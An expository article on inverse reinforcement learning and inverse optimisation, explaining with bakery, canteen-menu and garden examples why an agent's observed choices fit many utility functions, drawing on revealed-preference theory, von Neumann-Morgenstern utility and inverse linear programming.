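# Inferring an agent's utility from its behaviour: inverse reinforcement learning as inverse optimisation, and why the problem has no unique answer

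## What does it mean to infer an agent's utility from its behaviour?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of what it does. The agent may be a person, an animal, a firm or a computer program, as long as someone can observe its choices. IRL belongs to the wider field of inverse optimisation, which reverses ordinary optimisation by starting from decisions and looking for an objective that would make them best. IRL does this for agents that act over time, where each action changes the situation the agent faces next.

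Suppose a woman goes out for bread, passes the bakery on the corner and buys a loaf at another bakery two streets away. A neighbour who sees this will probably conclude, reasonably, that she prefers the second bakery's bread, but other explanations fit equally well. She may enjoy the exercise, or she may believe, wrongly, that the corner bakery closes on Mondays. To infer her preference from the walk, the neighbour has to assume something about what the woman knows and how well she acts on her wishes.

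### From an objective to behaviour

A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. If the corner loaf gets a 6 and the second bakery's loaf a 10, the woman prefers the second loaf. For behaviour that unfolds over time, researchers usually attach numbers to the separate steps instead, in a model called a Markov decision process (MDP). In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) define an MDP by its states, actions, transition probabilities, distribution over starting states, reward function and discount factor. In the bread example, the states are places along the street, and the actions are "buy" and "walk on". The transition probabilities are the chances of reaching each next state, given the present state and the action. "Markov" means that these chances depend on nothing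 earlier, so the chance of finding bread at the second bakery does not depend on the route she took there.

The reward function assigns a number to each step, which consists of a state, an action and the state that follows. Suppose each street she walks has a reward of −1, the corner loaf 6 and the second loaf 10. Each reward is multiplied by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step it lies in the future. The return is the sum of these discounted rewards. With γ = 0.9, buying at the corner has a return of 6. Walking on gives −1 at once, −1 a step later and 10 a step after that, so its return is −1 + 0.9 × (−1) + 0.81 × 10 = 6.2. When the outcome is uncertain, the agent chooses by expected return, the average over possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. If the second bakery is sold out one morning in ten, the expected return of walking on falls to 5.39,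 and the corner loaf becomes the better choice.

A policy is a rule that specifies what the agent does in each state, or the probability of each action it might take there. "Walk on until the second bakery, then buy" is a policy. A policy covers every state, including those the agent seldom reaches, so observers rarely have a complete one. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a car merging into motorway traffic. There are datasets of the paths that real cars took, but no table of what drivers would do in every situation.

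The last term is argmax: the option, or set of options, at which a function takes its highest value. The maximum itself is a number, here 6.2, while the argmax is the choice that attains it, here "walk on". An optimal policy is then an argmax of expected return:

π* ∈ argmax over π of E[ R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … ],

where R₀, R₁ and so on are the rewards the agent collects, step by step, when it follows the policy π.

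### From behaviour to an objective

The forward problem is to find the policy for a given MDP, including its reward function. Reinforcement learning methods solve it by trial and error. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike and colleagues (2018) describe a reinforcement learning algorithm as a mapping from a reward function to behaviour, and IRL as the inverse of that mapping. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey for economists and computer scientists, Rawat and Rust (2026) write the forward mapping as π = f(β, r, p), where π is the policy, β the discount factor, r the reward function and p the agent's beliefs about how actions lead to new states. They then ask whether f can be inverted.

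In the bread example, suppose the neighbour knows every number except x, the reward of the second loaf, and sees the woman walk on. If she maximises her return, then −1.9 + 0.81x must be at least 6, so x must be at least about 9.75. The neighbour learns only this range for x, because the woman's choice shows which option was better but not by how much.

Even this modest answer depends on the assumption that she maximises her return. That assumption is a behavioural model, a rule for how an agent's reward function produces its policy, and Skalse and Abate stress that every IRL method needs one. A different model gives a different answer from the same walk. Many researchers assume that agents are Boltzmann-rational, meaning that they choose each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so better actions are more likely but not certain. With returns of 6.2 and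 6, and a noise parameter of 1, a Boltzmann-rational woman would walk on about 55 mornings in a hundred, and a single walk would not exclude any value of x. An agent who always took the worse of the two options would also have walked on if x were below 9.75.

Economists tend to explain irregular behaviour differently. In the models that Rawat and Rust describe, the agent always takes the best action, but partly for reasons the observer cannot see, such as a sore foot. Under a standard assumption about how these hidden influences vary, the choice probabilities take the same exponential form. Researchers can therefore treat the same choice as either a mistake or a good decision based on private information.

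The utility we infer depends on what we assume about the agent's beliefs, as well as its mistakes. The neighbour's calculation assumed that the woman knows the street. Economists often make the corresponding assumption, called rational expectations, that the agent's beliefs about what will follow an action match the true probabilities. We can also hold the reward fixed and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite work by Anderson and colleagues on professional tennis players, who can safely be assumed to want to win. Because the reward is known, the direction of their serves gives evidence of how they think each serve affects their chances.

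### Where the question arose

Economists were the first to develop a method for this. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed studying consumers through their purchases instead of their utilities, which nobody could measure. If a shopper can afford either of two bundles of goods and buys the first, the shopper has revealed a preference for it over the second. Much of the later theory concerns whether *any* sensible utility function fits the purchases. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that a continuous, increasing and concave utility function fits a finite list of purchases at known prices exactly when the revealed preferences meet a consistency condition that rules out certain cycles.

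Control engineers came to the question separately. Rawat and Rust trace inverse optimal control to Rudolf Kalman, who studied it in 1964 for linear systems with quadratic costs. Operations researchers followed in the 1990s, at first with networks. Chan, Mahmood and Zhu recount in *Inverse Optimization* (2021) that Burton and Toint estimated the costs of a network's links from paths assumed to be shortest, and that Ahuja and Orlin showed in 2001 that the inverse of a linear programme can also be a linear programme. Not all of this work tries to infer preferences. Chan and colleagues distinguish estimation, where the analyst wants to learn an objective, from design, where the analyst sets prices or incentives so that a desired decision becomes the best one for the people facing them.

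The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the problem to machine learning researchers in 1998. *Inverse reinforcement learning conditioned on brain scan* (2019) reproduces his formulation. An observer has measurements of an agent's behaviour over time in a variety of circumstances, measurements of the agent's sensory inputs, and a model of the physical environment, including the agent's body. From these, the observer must determine the reward function that the agent is optimising.

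Each item on Russell's list helps the observer infer the agent's utility. The observer needs to see the agent in more than one situation, because its behaviour in one doesn't show how it would respond in another. The sensory inputs matter because an agent acts on what it perceives. A "closed" sign in the corner bakery's window, for example, would change what we could infer from the woman's walk. The model of the environment lets the observer compute what the alternatives would have led to. The behavioural model is not a numbered item, but the word "optimising" implies it.

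Two years later, Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) turned this into a mathematical problem about MDPs. They characterised the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, and derived three algorithms, two for an observer who knows the whole policy and one for an observer who has only a finite set of trajectories. The largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where Barnes and colleagues fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of route recommendations by 16 to 24 per cent.

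For most of this history, the fields had little contact with one another. *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization* (Junca and Leiva, 2025) still describes the relationship between IRL and inverse optimisation as underexplored, even though both address the same problem.

### Imitating an agent and knowing what it values

Ng and Russell had two uses in mind. One is apprenticeship learning, in which a machine learns a skill from an expert's example, and the other is finding out which reward a natural system is optimising. What counts as a good answer is very different for each use.

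The first use is attractive because reward functions are hard to write by hand. Junca and Leiva give the example of driving, where a designer would have to decide how much weight to give speed, safety and cost. With IRL the designer can infer the balance from a good driver's behaviour. The designer needs only a reward function that leads to good driving, which may not be the driver's own. Abbeel and Ng (2004) made this precise in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assumed that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed or distance from the car in front. The expected return is then the same weighted sum of the features' expected discounted totals. A learner that matches the expert's totals therefore gets the same return as the expert for any weights, and may never discover the expert's actual weights. Arora and Doshi describe a well-known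 application in which engineers used IRL to learn an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features and then trained a model helicopter to fly advanced manoeuvres. The learned weights did not have to match the pilot's own for the helicopter to fly well.

An imitator could also copy the expert's actions directly, without inferring a reward, which is called behaviour cloning. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) compares the two approaches for an expert who demonstrates routes through a city. Cloning learns which turn the expert takes at each junction, while IRL looks for what makes one route better than another. Arora and Doshi, following Russell, argue that a reward function transfers better than a policy, because a slight change in the environment can make the policy useless, but the learner can still compute a new one from the reward function.

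This argument for IRL is less straightforward than it first appears, however, because utilities that produce the same behaviour in one environment can produce different behaviour in another. Suppose one woman has x = 10 and another has x = 20. Both walk past the corner bakery, so an imitator on that street can use either value. If the second bakery moves two streets further away, the return of walking on becomes about 3.1 for the first woman and 9.7 for the second, against 6 at the corner, so the first buys at the corner and the second keeps walking. Skalse and Abate show that, for the behavioural models in common use, the ambiguity does no harm while the learner stays in the environment where it learned the reward, but there is no guarantee that it will behave well in a new one.

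Someone who wants to know what an agent values needs the right reward function, or at least the features of it that bear on the question. Economists are often in this position. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, and the tax has varied so little that past data could not show what a lower one would do. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and then computed their choices under others. They found that a lower tax on new cars with a higher one on fuel could leave most citizens better off, raise revenue and cut emissions. A model that perfectly reproduced how Danes buy cars today would not have helped predict these effects, and a wrong set of preferences that happened to fit today's purchases could have led to bad advice.

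The difference also affects how researchers measure success. Arora and Doshi recommend computing how much value the learned policy loses relative to the expert's policy, as measured by the expert's true reward. This is a sensible test of how well the learner performs the task, but a poor test of whether researchers have understood the expert, because the loss can be zero even when the learned reward is wrong.

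### Why the problem is ill-posed

In 1902 the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard set out three conditions that a well-posed problem satisfies. A solution exists, there is only one, and it changes continuously with the data, so that a small measurement error changes the answer only slightly. Predicting how heat will spread through a metal bar from its initial temperatures meets all three. A problem that fails any of them is ill-posed.

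IRL meets the condition of existence, though in a rather empty way. As Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out, a reward function that assigns the same number to every state and action makes all behaviour optimal, including whatever the observer has seen. (Afriat's theorem avoids this by requiring that utility increase with the quantity of goods, which is why a shopper's purchases can contradict it.)

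Uniqueness is the first condition to fail. The constant reward fits the behaviour, as do the agent's real reward and any rescaling of it by a positive factor. Doubling every number in the bread example, for instance, doesn't change the woman's walk. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy and treated it as a key issue in all three of their settings. Watching the agent for longer in the same environment doesn't resolve it, because two reward functions that lead to the same policy there predict the same behaviour.

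Continuity can fail too, at least for an observer who assumes perfect optimality. An optimal policy, in Skalse and Abate's definition, gives positive probability only to optimal actions. If the woman walks on every morning, x can be anything from about 9.75 upwards. If her policy is to buy at the corner one morning in a thousand, both options must be optimal, so their returns must be equal and x must be about 9.75. A tiny change in behaviour therefore reduces an infinite range to a single point. Hardly anyone would believe that inference about a real person, who was more likely in a hurry that day, and this is one practical reason to use behavioural models that allow for error.

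*Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (2024) describes a line of recent work that asks for the whole set of reward functions compatible with a policy, instead of for one of them. This makes the answer unique, because a given policy in a given environment has exactly one such set. But the set still includes the constant reward, and an observer needs some basis other than the policy for picking out the agent's own reward.

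## Why does a best choice reveal so little about the utility behind it?

The ambiguity in the bakery example doesn't depend on distance, time or the discount factor. It arises even when an agent picks once from a short list. Suppose three people choose between dishes A, B and C at a canteen. Ruth's utilities for the dishes are 10, 9 and 0, Sam's are 10, 1 and 0, and Tess's are 10, 0 and 9. All three order A. Someone who sees only their orders cannot tell that Ruth likes B almost as much as A, that Sam likes B barely more than C, or that Tess likes C much more than B.

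### Different utilities with the same argmax

Write u(a) for the utility of option a, and let f be any strictly increasing function, meaning that a larger input always gives a larger output. Doubling is one example, and so is squaring, as long as no utility is negative. Then, for every pair of options a and b,

u(a) ≥ u(b) exactly when f(u(a)) ≥ f(u(b)).

An option a is in the argmax of u if u(a) ≥ u(b) for every b on the menu. If f is strictly increasing, this holds exactly when f(u(a)) ≥ f(u(b)) for every b, so u and f(u) have the same argmax.

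The constant utility is a more extreme case, because it fits any behaviour. If u(a) = c for every option, then u(a) ≥ u(b) for every pair, so the argmax is the whole menu and anything Ruth orders maximises u. An observer therefore has to rule out the constant utility by assumption.

A person's utility function determines their scale of preferences, but many different functions give the same scale. Hicks and Allen (1934), in *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value*, credit Vilfredo Pareto with showing this. Marshall, Walras and Edgeworth had thought that utility could be measured, given enough facts. Hicks and Allen illustrate Pareto's point with five positions, each better than the last. We could number them 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, or 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, or 1, 2, 4, 5, 7, and the person's behaviour would fit each series equally well. Economists call a utility ordinal when only the order of its numbers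 means anything, and cardinal when the sizes of the differences mean something too.

Hicks and Allen then went through consumer theory to see which concepts they could keep. They had to drop marginal utility, the extra utility from a little more of some good, because it changes whenever we transform the utility. They could still use the rate at which a person would give up one good for another, because a transformation multiplies both goods' marginal utilities by the same factor and leaves their ratio unchanged.

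The older definition of complementary goods also failed. Edgeworth and Pareto had called two goods complementary if more of one raises the marginal utility of the other. Suppose a person's utility is the number of cups of tea multiplied by the number of biscuits. Another biscuit then makes an extra cup worth more. But the logarithm, which is strictly increasing, turns this product into a sum, and then another biscuit doesn't change the value of an extra cup. Both utilities lead to the same choices between combinations of tea and biscuits, so those choices can't settle whether the goods are complementary in this sense. More generally, choices of this kind give no evidence for a claim about an agent's values if the claim is true of one utility but false of a strictly increasing transformation of it.

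### One menu, many menus and lotteries

A single choice reveals even less about a utility than a full ranking does, because utilities that rank the options differently can still agree on the best one. Ruth and Sam rank the dishes identically, so each one's utility is an increasing transformation of the other's. Tess ranks them differently but also orders A. Ignoring ties, ten dishes can be ranked in about 3.6 million ways, and when someone orders one dish from the full menu, 362,880 of those rankings remain possible.

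We can learn more about a person's utility by seeing them choose from other menus. On a day when A has run out, Ruth and Sam order B while Tess orders C. If the kitchen kept removing whichever dish the diner had just ordered, nine orders would be enough to rank all ten dishes. But Ruth and Sam rank the dishes identically, so they would order the same thing from any menu of dishes, and we could not tell their utilities apart this way.

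Ruth and Sam would choose differently if the canteen offered B for certain or a gamble on a coin toss that gives A on heads and C on tails. The toss has an expected utility of 5 for both. Ruth prefers B, which has a utility of 9 for her, while Sam prefers the toss because B is worth only 1 to Sam.

| Diner | Utilities of A, B, C | From A, B and C | From B and C | From B and an even lottery of A and C |
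|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 10, 9, 0 | A | B | B (9 against 5) |
| Sam | 10, 1, 0 | A | B | lottery (5 against 1) |
| Tess | 10, 0, 9 | A | C | lottery (9.5 against 0) |

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved how much one can learn in this way. They considered an agent who can compare any two lotteries, and placed three further conditions on the comparisons:

- Preferences are transitive, so an agent who prefers L to M and M to N also prefers L to N.
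- They are continuous, so if M lies between L and N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
- They are independent of shared alternatives. An agent who prefers L to M also prefers a 30 per cent chance of L to a 30 per cent chance of M, when the other 70 per cent brings the same thing in both cases.

An agent who meets these conditions chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function u. This function is unique up to its scale and zero point, so any other function v that fits has the form v = αu + β, with α positive.

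The proof also gives a way to measure the utility. We set A at 10 and C at 0, and vary the chance of A in the lottery until the diner is indifferent between the lottery and B. Ruth is indifferent when the chance of A is 90 per cent, so her utility for B is 9. Sam is indifferent at 10 per cent. An observer who can't ask about indifference can use choices to narrow down the utility of B, since each well-placed choice halves the range in which it can lie. Ten such choices locate it to within about 0.01 on this scale.

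Replacing u with αu + β, where α is positive, doesn't change the ranking of lotteries, because each expected value is just multiplied by α and increased by β. Utilities of 120, 118 and 100 therefore describe Ruth as well as 10, 9 and 0 do. Squaring her utilities, which gives 100, 81 and 0, can change the ranking. If the lottery has an 85 per cent chance of A, B has the higher expected utility under her original utilities, by 9 to 8.5, but the lottery has the higher one under the squared utilities, by 85 to 81.

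Since the scale and zero point are arbitrary, we can't meaningfully call A twice as good as another dish, or say that Ruth wants it more than Sam does. We can still compare differences in utility for one person, as we can compare differences between temperatures in Celsius. For Ruth, the step from C to B is nine times the step from B to A.

It is less clear what the 9 measures. According to the encyclopedia entry *Utility, Von Neumann-Morgenstern*, this kind of utility is cardinal only in relation to lotteries. Ruth may enjoy B almost as much as A, or she may enjoy it half as much and dislike gambling with her lunch. Her choices among lotteries would look the same either way. People also do not always meet the theorem's conditions. In experiments based on the Allais paradox, many people make pairs of choices that violate independence, and no utility of this kind fits both choices. Researchers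 can also look for cardinal information in how often an agent makes mistakes, under assumptions that come up later.

### Which choices fit any utility at all?

The example gave Ruth, Sam and Tess their utilities. With a real person, the observer first has to ask whether any utility could have produced the choices. Samuelson's condition, now called the weak axiom of revealed preference, tests this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives a version for menus. If an agent chooses X when Y is available, the agent must not choose Y but not X from any other menu containing both.

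If an observer sees choices from every possible menu, this condition is enough to give a ranking. Suppose a diner chose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Whichever dish the diner then picked from all three, another dish on the menu would have beaten it in a pair, which the condition forbids. Cycles are therefore impossible. A ranking of finitely many dishes also gives us a utility, because we can assign each dish the number of dishes it beats.

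Shoppers are harder to study, because an observer sees only what they chose at past prices. A test that compares purchases two at a time can then miss a cycle of three or more, so economists exclude cycles of every length. A purchase reveals a strict preference over any bundle that was cheaper, since the shopper could have bought that bundle and used the money left over to improve on it. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) forbids any cycle of revealed preferences that contains a strict one.

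Suppose that in the first week a loaf costs £1 and a cheese £2, and a shopper spends £9 on one loaf and four cheeses. She could have bought four loaves and one cheese for £6. In the second week the prices are reversed, and she spends £9 on four loaves and one cheese, though one loaf and four cheeses would have cost £6. She has revealed a strict preference for each bundle over the other. Unless her tastes changed between the two weeks, no utility that increases with the amount of food can explain both purchases.

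GARP is the consistency condition in Afriat's theorem, from *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data* (1964), which appeared in a journal in 1967. A finite list of purchases that satisfies it always fits some utility. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, give a short proof, in which a system of inequalities connects the purchases to the utility. Write xᵗ for the bundle bought in week t and pᵗ for that week's prices, so that pᵗ·x is what a bundle x would have cost. The purchases satisfy GARP exactly when there are numbers uᵗ, and positive numbers λᵗ, such that

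uˢ ≤ uᵗ + λᵗ pᵗ·(xˢ − xᵗ) for every pair of weeks s and t.

Here uᵗ is the utility of the bundle from week t, and λᵗ is roughly what one more pound would have been worth to the shopper that week. Finding these numbers, or showing that there are none, is a linear programme, which a computer can solve quickly even for long lists. The numbers then give a utility for every bundle, including those she never bought:

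U(x) = the smallest, over all weeks t, of uᵗ + λᵗ pᵗ·(x − xᵗ).

Each week puts an upper bound on U. Any bundle she could have afforded in week t has utility at most uᵗ, the utility of what she bought, so her purchase was optimal.

The same inequalities show how loosely purchases determine a utility. Suppose the shopper had bought the four loaves and one cheese in the first week and the one loaf and four cheeses in the second, paying £6 each time. Each bundle would have cost £9 in the other week. With λ equal to 1 in both weeks, the inequalities require only that the two bundles' utilities differ by no more than 3. One utility that fits puts the bread-heavy bundle ahead by 2, another puts the cheese-heavy bundle ahead by 2, and a third makes them equal. These utilities rank the bundles differently, so they are not just rescalings of one another. *Adversarial Radar Inference* (2020) applies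 the theorem to radar systems and describes it as "set-valued" identification of an argmax system, because it gives a set of utilities instead of a single one.

Afriat's utility is also concave, meaning that a mixture of two bundles is worth at least the corresponding average of their utilities. With a single good, each extra unit adds no more utility than the last. Echenique (2019), in *New developments in revealed preference theory*, stresses that a concave, increasing utility fits exactly the same sets of purchases as a much weaker assumption does, namely that some slightly different bundle would always have been better. Fitting a concave utility to shopping records is therefore no evidence that the shopper has diminishing returns.

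More records would not change this much. *Revealed Convex Preference* (2026) describes a 2015 result by Reny, who extended Afriat's theorem to infinitely many purchases. If the purchases satisfy GARP, they can still be explained by a convex preference, one where a mixture of two equally good bundles is at least as good as either. So however long we watch a consistent shopper who pays a constant price per unit, we can never prove from her purchases that her preferences are not convex. Her purchases can be more informative under bulk discounts and other non-linear prices, because these change the shape of the set of bundles she can afford.

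### When the size of a reward does matter

Only the order of the numbers matters for the quantity the agent maximises, but more than their order matters for the parts that make up that quantity.

Suppose an agent maximises the undiscounted sum of its rewards over three steps. One course of action brings a reward of 1 at each step, and the other brings a single reward of 2 and then nothing. The agent chooses the first, because 3 is more than 2. Squaring the totals gives 9 and 4, so the choice stays the same, as the proof above guarantees. But squaring each reward before adding gives totals of 3 and 4, so the agent switches to the second, even though squaring preserves the order of the individual rewards.

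Behaviour over time therefore carries some information about the size of rewards. Suppose we don't know the reward values, except that a step without a reward counts as 0. If the agent chooses three small rewards over one large one, the large one is worth at most three times as much as a small one. If it also chooses the large one over a single small one, the large one is worth at least as much as the small one. Offering different numbers of small rewards would narrow the ratio further. Some other changes to rewards over time leave behaviour unchanged, and a later section describes them.

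Lotteries work in the same way. Squaring the expected utilities of whole lotteries would not change Ruth's choices, but squaring her utilities for the dishes does. This is because a lottery's expected utility is a weighted sum of the utilities of its dishes.

Echenique shows that this additive structure also makes a theory easier to refute. A single purchase can never violate GARP, but it can rule out the theory that a buyer's utility is the undiscounted sum of the same increasing function applied to the money she buys for this year and for next. Suppose a pound for this year costs £1 and a pound for next year costs £2, and she buys £1 for this year and £3 for next, at a total cost of £7. Swapping the two amounts would have given her the same total utility for £5, leaving £2 to buy more. A theory that gives the years different weights could still explain her purchase if she cares more about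 next year.

In 1937, a year before he turned from utilities to purchases, Samuelson used choices over time to measure utility. He obtained a cardinal utility by assuming that people add up discounted utilities when they plan ahead. His paper is now famous as the origin of discounted utility, but Fievet (2021) argues that it was mainly about measurement and that its treatment of time was a by-product. Any measurement of this kind depends on the agent really adding things up. If a person cares about variety, or about whether things are improving, the total isn't a sum of separate parts, and the sizes of the utilities we infer by assuming a sum may not describe anything about that person.

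### What the agent believes and which options it sees

So far the observer has known the diner's options and assumed that the diner knew them too. Critics of revealed preference object that this assumption is often false.

Suppose someone in the kitchen has swapped the labels on B and C. On a day without A, Tess reaches for the dish labelled C and gets B. An observer who knows the dishes but not what Tess has read will conclude that she prefers B to C, and so rule out her true utilities. Inferring utilities from choices between lotteries has the same weakness. If Ruth believes that the coin lands on heads 95 per cent of the time, the toss is worth 9.5 to her and she takes it over B. An observer who thinks Ruth knows the coin is fair will put her utility for B at 5 or less, when it is 9. Similarly, a diner who orders B without noticing A on the menu reveals a preference for B over C, but not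 how A compares with either.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes cases where the menu changes the choice. Erna, a dinner guest, politely takes nothing when one apple is left in the fruit basket, but she would have taken the apple if there had also been an orange. Her choices violate Samuelson's condition, although they are not irrational. In another example, a visitor accepts a friend's offer of tea instead of going home, but leaves in a hurry when the friend next offers a choice of tea or cocaine.

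The usual reply is to describe the options more fully. Taking the last piece of fruit is a different act from taking an apple while an orange remains, and once we treat them as separate options, Erna is consistent. The visitor has learned something about the friend from the offer, so tea at that house is no longer the same option. These descriptions seem right to me. But if we can split options whenever choices conflict, no pattern of behaviour can violate the condition. The observer has to decide which differences between situations the agent cares about, and that is already an assumption about its values.

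The philosopher Daniel Hausman argues that preferences cannot simply be choices, because many choices depend on what people expect to follow from them. Someone may pick one sweet over another just because they like it better, but someone picking a university course is acting on beliefs about where it will lead. The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer reply that standard economics does not deal with mental processes, and that a preference is only a summary of choices. Their position is consistent, but it means there is nothing behind the choices to infer.

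Others take a position in between. Don Ross holds that preferences are real if attributing them helps us explain and predict behaviour in ways we otherwise couldn't, so animals and machines could have them too. Francesco Guala regards them as dispositions that depend on beliefs and can rest on many different underlying mechanisms. Johanna Thoma and Kate Vredenburgh argue that economists often have good reasons, for their purposes, to treat the causes of choice as a black box. A canteen manager deciding how much of each dish to cook has such a reason, as long as the diners' beliefs stay the same. If the diners learn that B contains peanuts, their past orders no longer predict their choices well, and the manager would need to know what they had wanted from B.

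Economists also have technical replies. In a laboratory they can state the menu and the probabilities, which removes much of the doubt. Outside it, they can try to infer beliefs and utility together. In 1954 Leonard Savage gave conditions under which choices among bets determine both a probability for each event and a utility up to scale and zero point. In a simple example from Echenique, a risk-averse person who arranges to have more money if it rains than if it stays dry must either think rain is more likely or be able to buy money for rainy days more cheaply. This inference holds only if money is worth the same to her in either weather. If she sells ice cream and loses her income when it rains, she may buy the same bet while thinking rain unlikely.

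## Which objectives make a given decision optimal?

Afriat's inequalities turn a list of purchases into a linear programme whose solutions are utilities that fit those purchases. Operations researchers do something similar for many other kinds of decision, from traffic routes to cancer treatments, but they usually assume a form for the objective first. For example, they might assume it is a weighted sum and look only for the weights. This excludes most of the increasing transformations from the last section, because the square of a weighted sum is not a weighted sum. Many objectives remain, and in simple problems we can write down exactly which ones.

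### The inverse-feasible set

In their review, which appeared in *Operations Research* in 2025, Chan and colleagues call the decision maker's own problem the forward problem. The decision maker chooses x from a set X of feasible options to maximise an objective f(x, θ), where θ stands for the parameters that the observer doesn't know. If the observer sees the decision x̂, the inverse-feasible set contains every θ that makes x̂ optimal:

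Θ(x̂) = { θ : x̂ ∈ argmax over x in X of f(x, θ) }.

Suppose a gardener called Nell has four beds for tomatoes and beans, and enough tomato seedlings for three. She can divide a bed between the two crops. Write x₁ and x₂ for the number of beds of each, and t₁ and t₂ for what a bed of each is worth to her. Her forward problem is to

maximise t₁x₁ + t₂x₂ subject to x₁ + x₂ ≤ 4, x₁ ≤ 3, x₁ ≥ 0 and x₂ ≥ 0.

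Nell plants three beds of tomatoes and one of beans, so x̂ = (3, 1). She could have grown beans in place of some tomatoes, and since she didn't, t₁ must be at least t₂. She could also have left the last bed empty, so t₂ must be at least 0. Every other feasible plan combines these two changes, so the two inequalities define the whole inverse-feasible set, t₁ ≥ t₂ ≥ 0. This set is a cone, meaning it contains every positive multiple of each member. Values of (2, 1), (200, 100) and (5, 5) all fit, as does (0, 0), which describes a gardener who doesn't care what she grows.

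The next summer is dry. A bed of tomatoes needs two tanks of water, a bed of beans needs one, and Nell has four tanks, so her constraint is now 2x₁ + x₂ ≤ 4. She plants two beds of tomatoes and no beans. The same water would have grown four beds of beans, so 2t₁ ≥ 4t₂, and the cone narrows to t₁ ≥ 2t₂ with t₂ ≥ 0. If she switched entirely to beans in a third summer, when tomatoes needed three times as much water as beans, we would know that a bed of tomatoes is worth between two and three times as much to her as a bed of beans. We learn more about Nell's values by changing her constraints, as we did about Ruth's by changing the odds of a lottery, but we would have learned nothing more by watching Nell repeat the first summer's decision.

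### How an inverse linear programme becomes a linear programme

The definition of the inverse-feasible set compares the observed decision with every alternative, which is easy for Nell's decision but impossible in practice for a railway timetable. Ahuja and Orlin avoided this comparison by using duality in *Inverse Optimization* (2001). Their forward problem minimises a cost, but the same argument applies to maximisation problems such as a gardener's.

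Every linear programme has a dual, a second programme that attaches a price to each constraint of the first. The price is roughly what one more unit of the scarce resource would be worth. In the first summer, let p be the price of a bed and q the price of enough seedlings to fill one, and let m₁ and m₂ be the prices of the two rules against planting a negative amount. Nell's plan is optimal exactly when some set of prices, none of them negative, meets two conditions. One is that the prices account for the value of each crop:

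t₁ = p + q − m₁ and t₂ = p − m₂.

The other condition, complementary slackness, is that a constraint with room to spare has a Lagrange multiplier of zero. For example, a gardener who leaves a bed empty would gain nothing from having another bed.

The second condition multiplies the prices by the spare room in the plan. This makes a forward problem awkward, because the solver has to find both. In an inverse problem the observer has already seen the plan, so the condition only determines which prices must be zero. Nell used all her beds and all her seedlings, so p and q can be positive. She planted some of each crop, so m₁ and m₂ are zero. This leaves t₁ = p + q and t₂ = p, and since neither price can be negative, we get t₁ ≥ t₂ ≥ 0 again. The equations are linear in the unknowns, however many crops and constraints there are.

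To choose one objective from the set, the classical inverse problem starts from a prior guess and finds the nearest inverse-feasible objective to it. Suppose that before the first summer a neighbour guessed that Nell's values were (1, 2). Ahuja and Orlin measure distance by the 1-norm, the sum of the absolute changes. Absolute values are not linear, but we can write each change as an increase minus a decrease, α − β, with neither negative, and minimise the sum of all the increases and decreases:

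minimise α₁ + β₁ + α₂ + β₂ subject to p + q = 1 + α₁ − β₁ and p = 2 + α₂ − β₂,

where no variable is negative. This is a linear programme too. Measuring distance by the largest single change also gives one. Ahuja and Orlin proved further that, under mild conditions, whenever a computer can solve a forward problem with linear costs in polynomial time, it can solve the inverse problem in polynomial time as well, for either measure of distance. So the ambiguity in an inferred objective of this kind doesn't come from a shortage of computing power.

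Problems with whole-number decisions are harder because they have no comparably short test of optimality. Chan and colleagues describe an algorithm by Wang that compares the observed decision with alternatives one at a time. It picks an objective, solves the forward problem, and checks whether the solution beats the observed decision under that objective. If it does, the algorithm adds an inequality that excludes the objective and tries again.

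### What the nearest objective is worth

By straight-line distance, the objective in the cone nearest to the neighbour's guess of (1, 2) is (1.5, 1.5). This lies on the cone's edge, where Nell's plan ties with others. Her three beds of tomatoes and one of beans are worth 6, but so are four beds of beans. Someone who used the inferred values to plan a garden for Nell could therefore leave out the tomatoes. Any guess outside the cone leads to a tie like this, because the nearest point in the cone is on its edge. A guess of (3, 1) is inside the cone, so the method returns it unchanged.

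Under the 1-norm, even the nearest objective is not unique, since (1, 1), (2, 2) and every point on the line between them are at distance 1 from the guess. These happen to be rescalings of one another, so it makes little difference which we pick. But the straight-line answer also depended on a choice of distance, and nothing in Nell's behaviour favours one distance over another.

How much this matters depends on why someone wants the objective. In one of the design problems Chan and colleagues describe, a government sets road tolls so that the safest routes for hazardous materials are also the cheapest for the carrier. It already knows the carrier's costs and wants to collect as little as possible, so the smallest change is the right answer, apart from the ties. Seismologists also have a good reason to stay near a prior guess. Ahuja and Orlin explain that seismologists assume seismic waves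 take the quickest path through the ground, and use the arrival times to correct what they already believe about the rock. This example has no agent, so an objective can fit a process without anyone pursuing it. The neighbour's guess about Nell has no such support, and the values inferred from it are only as good as the guess.

### When no objective fits

Suppose that in the first summer Nell had planted one bed of each crop and left two empty. None of her constraints would have been binding, so by complementary slackness every multiplier would have been zero, and so would t₁ and t₂. The decision (1, 1) is therefore optimal only for the zero objective. With any other weights, she could have done better by planting slightly more or slightly less of one crop.

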